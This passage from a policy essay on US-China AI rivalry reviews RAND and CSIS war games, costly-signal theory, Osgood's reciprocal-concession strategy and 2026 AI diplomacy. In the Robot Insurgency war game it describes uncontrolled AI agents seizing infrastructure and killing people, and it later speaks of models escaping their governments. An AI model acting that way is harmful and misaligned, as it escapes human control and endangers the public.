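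In Two Moonshots, the players first had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already done it, and they could not be sure of either. The company was asking for help, so it had a motive to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to get better at judging such claims, both foreign and domestic. Scholars of the security dilemma usually worry about what a government can't see in a rival's country. Here the government couldn't tell how far one of its own companies had advanced, so it could hardly have given Beijing a reliable account.

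Players also disagreed about what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Sharing that data might speed up research, but it would also tie the companies more closely to the state. By Kot's reasoning, China would then have more reason to treat American civilian AI as military.

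Players disagreed most about what AGI would do for the country that had it first. According to Predd and colleagues, players who expected a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

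In terms of the trust game, these players seem to have disagreed mainly about the value of winning alone, and less about whether China would hold back. If so, better intelligence about Chinese intentions would not have settled their argument. None of RAND's key takeaways concerns why China had started its program. The players could not have asked Chinese leaders whether they had acted out of fear of American AI or out of ambition, and the two motives would call for different responses.

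The link between belief and advice is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the players their beliefs. Someone who already wanted to outpace China had good reason to argue that AGI would be decisive. RAND could test whether beliefs affect advice by telling some groups that a lead would last three months and others that it would be permanent, then comparing their advice.

Players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had. An adviser who takes AGI to mean software that can do the work of a capable office worker has years to respond to the company's announcement, while one who takes it to mean a system that can quickly improve itself may feel there are only weeks.

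### When China may not be the attacker

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. The crisis in it is a cyberattack rather than a rival's program. Attackers have taken over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. Other countries report similar attacks. At first, the players do not know who or what is responsible.

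The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would keep China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they thought the United States and China would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. They saw that they could not mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. Fear of further attacks pushed them toward the more aggressive options.

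A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. An administration that had blamed China in the first week would by then have been mobilizing against the country whose help it most needed. Chinese leaders, who knew they had not attacked anyone, could easily have concluded from the mobilization that the United States was planning a war.

The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and critical infrastructure, and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Glaser's argument supports such measures because a government can adopt them before it knows what kind of rival it faces. Players made a similar choice in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, in which states race to acquire biological weapons developed with AI. In the ten runs described in the report *Infinite Potential*, the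 119 participants gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning, which threaten nobody.

### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tested the effect of opacity directly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so players would bring fewer opinions about China and the United States into the game.

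CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups, which received the same briefing except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. The first round involved only a crisis, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranked from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). Purple then attacked two Orange bases, killing four Green advisers among others. In the last round, it attacked many more targets, including Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

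| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis: mildest responses (level 1)** | 10 | 4 | No, for severity overall |
| **Crisis: middling responses (level 3)** | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No, for severity overall |
| **Limited attack: typical target** | Purple's decision systems | Purple's weapons | No |
| **Wide attack: typical response** | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

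Players who knew about Purple's AI thought it would detect small signals, so they could use gentler moves. The others used stronger moves, partly to find out what Purple could do. By the last round, they were arguing that Green had to escalate to de-escalate. This is some evidence that opacity makes people more aggressive, though only after fighting has started.

CSIS went further and concluded that the games ran counter to claims that AI triggers a security dilemma and leads to inadvertent escalation. The design can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and the games tested the effect of knowing about it. Testing the effect of AI itself would require another group facing a rival without it, which CSIS proposes for future research. The samples were also too small to detect many real effects. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the shares choosing an option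 would have to differ by about 40 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

A more basic problem is that CSIS scripted all of Purple's moves, each more violent than the last, so nothing Green did could frighten or reassure Purple. The games could show how people respond to an aggressor, but not how a spiral develops.

A small security dilemma arose in the players' discussions. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to watch Purple. Some players realized that Purple, or its warning software, might mistake this for preparation for an attack, and that Purple might then feel forced to deploy troops. They decided that the information was worth the risk. The states in Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* reason similarly when they break into a rival's networks to feel safer.

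The games are also relevant to MAIM, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage. Players who knew about Purple's AI hoped to slow or confuse the systems that advised its leaders, but they were wary of hitting large data centers. These often share sites with power and telephone networks, and the players thought Purple might see a strike on them as an attack on civilians. If real officials felt the same, a threat to bomb a rival's data centers would be less believable. Some players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

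Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published results in 2023 from a larger set of cyber and nuclear war games with 580 players. Players who feared hidden weaknesses in their own nuclear command systems saw no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The results suggest that the greater danger came from players who were confident they could hack the enemy's systems, because they planned more aggressive attacks on its forces. For AI, this means that learning more about a rival's program might calm a government, but might not if the government finds a way to hack it.

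### Games about the race itself

In Intelligence Rising, which covers a longer period, teams play governments or technology companies that are developing advanced AI. After 43 games, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that advanced AI typically leads to races between states or between companies. But the game starts in race-like conditions and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the frequency of races in it is weak evidence of how likely they are outside it. RAND introduced Breakwater, another simulation of US-China AI rivalry, in April 2026.

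TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

This looks like a spiral, but China's half of it came from the moderator's opinion of how China would react. Beijing responded to the real chip controls of October 2022 with trade measures, not an invasion. The game's ban was much broader, so the moderator may still have been right. But players who conclude from the game that chip bans lead to invasion are relying on the moderator's opinion.

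### Few runs, one side and no consequences

Girven, introducing the series for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run and six runs per scenario. Six runs are not many, even with a dozen players in each, because people in the same room influence one another. If players had disagreed about first-mover advantage in all six, that would still be statistically compatible with disagreement in only 61 percent of all such groups. The whole series therefore gives a much better idea of what players tend to ask for than of how they respond to any one crisis.

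Many of the players are not officials. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 15 of those were junior. Only the last run was made up entirely of current and former government staff. The experiments on elites and the public suggest that using players who aren't officials may matter less than one would expect. Still, analysts may know the arguments about superintelligence better than the average cabinet member does, and may divide over them more quickly.

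War on the Rocks warns that games also give players a strong bias toward action that real life does not. A president can wait for more evidence, but players are expected to recommend something before the game ends. Time pressure could add to this bias, since Kertzer and colleagues found that quick judgments favor retaliation. In October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned at first toward an air strike on Cuba and settled on a blockade only after several days of argument, so a two-hour exercise would have recorded the air strike as their choice.

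It's harder to say how the lack of real stakes affects players. They may be bolder because nobody will die, or more cautious because colleagues are watching and they gain nothing by winning.

The scenario also supplies the threat. Players in Two Moonshots start from a Chinese decision to race for AGI, which China's leaders have not visibly made. In July 2026, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure in a CSIS war game about Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Such a game can teach lawmakers which decisions they might face, but it may also leave them more convinced that China will attack, even though it provides no evidence of how likely an attack is. Yarhi-Milo's archival work found that leaders give great weight to vivid personal impressions, and an afternoon of responding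 to simulated attacks leaves such an impression.

A game can nevertheless expose a weak assumption while there is still time to drop it. In September 1964, American officials played a Pentagon war game called Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. The government began a sustained bombing campaign six months later anyway, with much the same result. People remember the games that proved right, so this example doesn't show that games usually are. The AI exercises have been useful in the same limited way, by showing that officials might have to decide whether to race before anyone in government could tell them whether AGI had arrived, who had it, or how long a lead would last.

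RAND and CSIS both put all their players on one side, so their exercises show only how Americans think China would react. CSIS recommends joint exercises with Chinese participants before a crisis over Taiwan. Some of the necessary contacts exist. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) discusses an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security in which one American has taken part for seven years. Members of the dialogue could play Two Moonshots in reverse, with a Chinese team learning that Washington has started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year. If the Chinese players who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted to race, while those more worried about safety wanted an entente, the same beliefs would be influencing both sides' choices.

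## Reassurance: costly signals and reciprocal concessions

If a Chinese team in such an exercise learned of an American crash program, the White House could tell the team that the program was purely defensive. The team would have little reason to believe this claim, because a government that wanted to dominate China would say the same thing.

James Fearon made this problem part of a theory of war in 1995. Governments know their own intentions better than anyone else does and often gain by misstating them, so rivals discount what they say. In 1997 he described the two kinds of costly signal that Yarhi-Milo and colleagues later tested on Israeli legislators: *tying hands* with a public commitment and *sinking costs* by incurring a cost at the outset. Fearon wrote mainly about threats, but Andrew Kydd applied similar logic to reassurance, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*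 (2005). Kydd argues that an act reassures only if a security-seeking state is willing to take it and an expansionist state would rather avoid it.

### Who finds the signal expensive

Suppose two kinds of state want their rival to hold back on AI. A security-seeking state gains 2 if the rival does so, because it is safer and can spend less. An expansionist state gains 3, because it can also exploit the rival's restraint. Either kind can send a signal to try to persuade the rival to hold back.

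| | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain if the rival holds back** | 2 | 3 |
| **Net gain after a signal that costs everyone 1** | 1 | 2 |
| **Net gain after a signal that costs everyone 2.5** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Net gain after an inspection that costs them 1 and 4** | 1 | −1 |

A signal that costs both states the same amount cannot deter only the expansionist state. If the cost is low, both states will send the signal. If the cost is 2.5, the peaceful state won't send it, but the expansionist state will still find it worthwhile. Inspection works because the expansionist state has more to lose. Both states give up some commercial secrets, but the expansionist state must also expose or shut down its weapons work.

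This depends on inspectors finding that work. If the expansionist state could move the work to an undeclared site, it might lose only 2 from inspection. It would then accept inspection and gain 1 overall, and its rival would learn nothing from its consent.

A peaceful state also has to expect its rival to reciprocate before it makes a concession. If opening its data centers is worth 1 when the rival responds with restraint and −1 when it doesn't, the expected value is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability the state assigns to restraint. The state will therefore open them only if *q* is above one half. Two governments could both be willing to accept inspectors, yet each wait for the other to go first.

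### Osgood's proposal

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested that one side should simply begin. He thought of his plan as an arms race in reverse, and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government that followed it would proceed roughly like this:

1. It announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps.
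2. It describes each step before taking it, sets a date and invites the rival to respond, without insisting on a particular response.
3. It takes the step on time even if the rival has promised nothing. The step has to be one that the rival can check.
4. It continues for a while without an answer, since a suspicious rival will need more than one step to change its mind.
5. It keeps enough military strength to survive if the rival takes advantage, and answers any aggression firmly but without escalating. Then it resumes the series.
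6. It takes larger steps as the rival reciprocates.

The small first step greatly reduces the trust a government needs. In the trust game, a state that held back alone got 0 instead of the 2 it would have had by racing too. Suppose its first step puts only a tenth of that difference at risk. If the rival ignores the step, the state loses 0.2. If the rival responds and both eventually hold back fully, the state gets 4 instead of 2. The step is worth taking when

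2*p* > 0.2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11,

where *p* is the chance that the rival will respond and keep responding. That is about 9 percent, compared with the two-thirds that a single large gamble required.

The weak point of Osgood's strategy is its reliance on the other state to keep responding. An expansionist state has good reason to return small concessions until its rival offers one worth exploiting. Osgood's later steps therefore need to resemble Kydd's inspection and burden a cheating state more than an honest one.

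### Does GRIT work?

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and concluded that it supported most of Osgood's advice. The typical experiment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent secretly followed a fixed program. In an experiment Lindskold and a colleague published that year, people cooperated more with an opponent who announced conciliatory moves and carried them out than with one who merely copied their last move. The same was true of groups, which is encouraging because groups are hard to reassure. But the players, mostly students, had little at stake, and the simulated opponent was never programmed to exploit them in the last round. Experiments like these can show that announcing a concession makes it more effective, but not that a general staff would respond the way students do.

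The best-known case began on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, President Kennedy called for a new attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he would halt production of strategic bombers. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

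The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He thought it supported the idea that symbolic gestures could reduce tension and open the way to agreements. He also conceded that the gestures required little sacrifice, since the United States had recently finished a series of tests and the Soviet bombers were probably due for retirement.

The main difficulty is that other causes could have produced the treaty without the speech. The missile crisis had already frightened both leaders, Moscow was quarreling with Beijing, and diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and any of these might have been enough. The quick Soviet replies are better evidence than the treaty that the speech mattered, because a general wish for calm would not explain why so much happened in June. Still, the thaw did little to slow either side's missile buildup.

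Mikhail Gorbachev gave up much more, though his first concession failed. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration called it propaganda and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times before ending it in early 1987. That December he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, including many of the tanks in Eastern Europe that would have led an invasion of the West. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

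Kydd regards these as costly signals that worked. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would hardly have given up the tanks he needed to do it. Western distrust faded as the concessions grew, which fits the theory better than it fits the view that hawks never change their minds.

Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev made his concessions. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that a failing economy left the Soviet Union little choice. Others credit Reagan's military buildup, which would make the episode a success for the deterrence model, and still others credit Gorbachev's own ideas. A concession such as withdrawing tanks can reassure a rival whatever the motive, because the tanks are gone, but the motive matters for predicting which states will make similar concessions. If decline produced Gorbachev's restraint, neither the United States nor China is likely to imitate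 him while it thinks it is gaining strength. Chinese leaders also remember the Soviet collapse. Xi told party officials in 2012 that it happened partly because Soviet leaders lost their convictions and nobody was man enough to resist.

### What could a government offer on AI?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses AI policies that could serve as costly signals. It adds two types of cost to Fearon's tying hands and sunk costs. A state incurs *installment costs* over time, for example by accounting for the chips in its data centers each year. It incurs *reducible costs* at first but can recover them later, for example by investing in interpretable AI systems. The paper's examples of tying hands include public policy statements and promises to test models,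 and its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and large testing facilities.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also offer transparency and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two countries could also work together against terrorists who want to make biological weapons with AI. Mazarr concedes that promises not to attack would accomplish little by themselves because the two countries don't trust each other enough.

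A useful signal has to be visible to the rival and disadvantage a cheater more than an honest state. A government will also want to know whether it can withdraw the concession if the rival exploits it. A concession that is easy to withdraw is safer for the state that makes it but less convincing to the rival.

| Signal | Can the rival see it? | Does it cost a cheater more? | Can the state take it back? |
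|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise to keep humans in charge of weapons** | It sees the promise, not the practice | Only if someone exposes the cheating | Yes, secretly |
| **Promise not to attack the rival's AI** | It sees the promise, not the preparations | Only after an attack | Yes, in a day |
| **Spending on safety and testing** | Mostly | No | Not the money already spent |
| **Accounting for chips** | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, if undeclared sites are hard to hide | Yes, but the rival would notice |
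| **Slower training of new models** | Barely | Yes, if it really slows down | Yes, quickly |
| **Telling the rival about flaws in its software** | Yes, for each flaw | Yes | No |

Spending on safety resembles the flat cost in the worked example. An aggressor also wants AI that obeys orders and works on the first attempt, so it would gladly pay for testing. Such spending may make AI less dangerous for everyone, but other states can learn little from it about how a government intends to use its AI.

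The last row is one way to apply Mazarr's idea of restraint in using new capabilities. Suppose an American AI model finds a flaw in software that runs Chinese power stations. If Washington reports the flaw, Chinese engineers can confirm that it is real and repair it. Washington then loses a way into the system, which would be a greater loss if it was planning an attack. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it had reported nine flaws and kept a tenth secret, but the nine repairs would still be worth more to them than a verbal assurance.

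Parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He proposes transparency, but he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall behind, and to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it. Hiding infrastructure would undercut transparency, and hardening it would worry a government that was counting on sabotage, as under MAIM. The plan would work best if the United States protected sites it had already declared.

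Mazarr's proposal also assumes that AI will advance gradually. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many small steps, so that no single moment would put either country at the other's mercy, and he reports that most accounts of Chinese officials' views also describe a gradual competition. If that is right, reassurance has time to work and an early mistake won't be fatal, though he admits that a sudden threshold could change this.

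### The trouble with slowing down

The most direct signal would be to develop AI more slowly. This would be a sacrifice, and a larger one for a state that expected to win. But a pause in training is hard to detect. When Kennedy stopped atmospheric nuclear tests, Soviet instruments could have detected an explosion if he had broken his word. A data center that stops training a new model may draw as much power as before, because its chips can answer customers' questions instead. A pause would therefore reassure a rival only if inspectors or some form of workload monitoring could confirm it, and neither is in place yet.

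American companies, not the government, would also have to do most of the slowing. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the race. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which was a real sacrifice. But few people had heard of Claude, so holding it back could not have reassured an official in Beijing. The paper attracted attention because its co-author Helen Toner was on the board of OpenAI, and the paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic.

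Four years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still treated the pace of development as a matter for companies. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that he said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked and were responsible for what their agents did. Dario Amodei did call for a slowdown in his September essay, but accepting an offer that keeps the chip restrictions would mean accepting permanent second place, and a security-seeking state might refuse it for the same reason as an expansionist one. Under Osgood's rules, Washington would have done better to offer a small concession that China could verify, on a fixed date, and to keep it separate from measures meant to hold China back.

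### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them as part of a broader effort to steady the relationship, as it had treated talks on climate, while the Americans saw a specialized channel for managing risk.

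In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was unusually specific, but by Kydd's test it reveals little about either country's aims, because no leader, peaceful or aggressive, wants a computer to start a nuclear war without permission. That also makes it believable. Neither government gave anything up or gained a way to check the other's command system. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration in Washington changed two months later.

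Talks resumed under Trump. During his visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Asia Times (2026) reports that when news of the first session came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Survey respondents in China had likewise taken a conciliatory American step as a sign of weakness.

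The session took place on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described it in advance as the first official meeting devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places it within a round of trade consultations and calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle the tariff negotiations, agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Their involvement gives the talks more political weight than those in Geneva had, but it could also allow the next trade dispute to disrupt the talks.

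### One agreement, two texts

After the summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to the American text, the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". Both texts include an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

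The difference in names is harmless, but the lack of detail about the channel could matter in a crisis. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel is also useful only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore stresses that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

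Fearon's problem remains even when a channel is well staffed. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players didn't know whether China was behind a wave of attacks. A Chinese official could have called to deny it, but a guilty government would have made the same call. The denial would be more convincing if it came with computer logs that outsiders could check and that a guilty state would be afraid to hand over. The governments could agree in advance on which records to exchange. Until then, they may get the most use from the channel by warning each other when their own models escape, since a state has little reason to confess to something embarrassing that didn't happen.

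The two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the Chinese statement about it gave few details and reported no major breakthroughs from the summit.

### November

In a November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected officials at the next session to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow down. Two days after the speech, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*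 (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

Four days after that, on Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department filed its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Such rules take a long time to write, so the timing may not have been a signal. The rule also doesn't prove that the offer to talk was insincere, since a government can want both fewer accidents and a bigger lead. But anyone in Beijing who doubted American intentions now had a costly, verifiable act to support that doubt and some friendly words against it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the tests of the two countries' détente.

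Reports of the meeting between Trump and Xi give three different accounts of what they agreed about AI. Trump said that they had agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent described a more definite agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

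Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major" military actions and operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Neither version settles whether an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour counts as involved. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions at all. China may have agreed in private, or Bessent may have overstated a general remark about human control. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

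It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it, but Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions no separate session. A November 24 caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Step | What the governments announced | What is known to operate |
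|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Each side's word |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | A new dialogue on AI | One session, in September |
| **Washington, September 2026** | Another session by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents | No confirmed session; no public procedures for the channel |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Nothing beyond Bessent's description |

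None of these steps tests GRIT, because Osgood wanted one side to make a concession first and invite the other to respond, whereas Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to things that require little sacrifice from either. Etzioni's case suggests that small gestures can still help if they come in a steady series and the other side answers each one. The 2026 meetings are at least a series, but the test ban came within eight weeks of Kennedy's speech and bound the United States and the Soviet Union to limits that instruments could mostly verify.

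### Would limits bind only the honest?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose an agreement to limit AI. They argue that Beijing wants limits because it "intends to cheat". They expect American courts and regulators to make companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies don't. They add that China is behind in chips and leading models, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of broken agreements, and recommend that the United States deny China technology and develop AI as fast as it can.

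The argument against relying on agreements is partly well founded. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its program, and an agreement about how people use AI would be at least as easy to break. The argument is therefore strong when applied to promises about human involvement in military decisions.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker against limits on compute. They deny that computing time can be subject to inspections or ceilings, but their own policy requires the United States to track chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing around the world. If the United States can track these well enough to keep them from China, it can probably also count a good part of what China has. Otherwise some will reach China despite the controls, as Dodge and Hochberg admit already happens. They could fairly answer that denial requires control only over American exports,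 while a limit also requires access to data centers full of Chinese chips. That is a reason to insist on access before agreeing to a limit.

Their main precedent also supports a different conclusion. They write that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better inspections would not have helped, but a stronger will to enforce the treaty might have. Detection sometimes did lead to a remedy with the Soviet Union. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

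Chinese officials have reason to doubt the claim that American law would hold the United States to its word, and one could easily write the same article with the countries reversed. Washington left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Washington also let the Geneva channel lapse.

Whether a limit favors China depends on its terms. Equal ceilings would let China catch up, as Dodge and Hochberg fear. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, and China would probably reject it, much as the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic weapons.

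GRIT doesn't require either government to believe the other is honest, because the first steps are small enough that either could absorb the loss, and cheating shows up early. Dodge and Hochberg consider China's intentions already clear, so they see nothing to learn from such steps. By the earlier calculation, a government that was 90 percent sure they were right could still find a small step worthwhile if it saw a 10 percent chance that China would reciprocate and keep doing so.

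That calculation fails if there are no small steps. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, even a brief pause might mean losing the contest, and a concession small enough to be safe would convince nobody, as Evan Montgomery argued about peaceful states in general. But Dodge and Hochberg describe a longer contest, citing estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last five to ten years. On that timetable, Washington could risk some small steps, and it would have more to bargain with now than after China had built its own supply of advanced chips.
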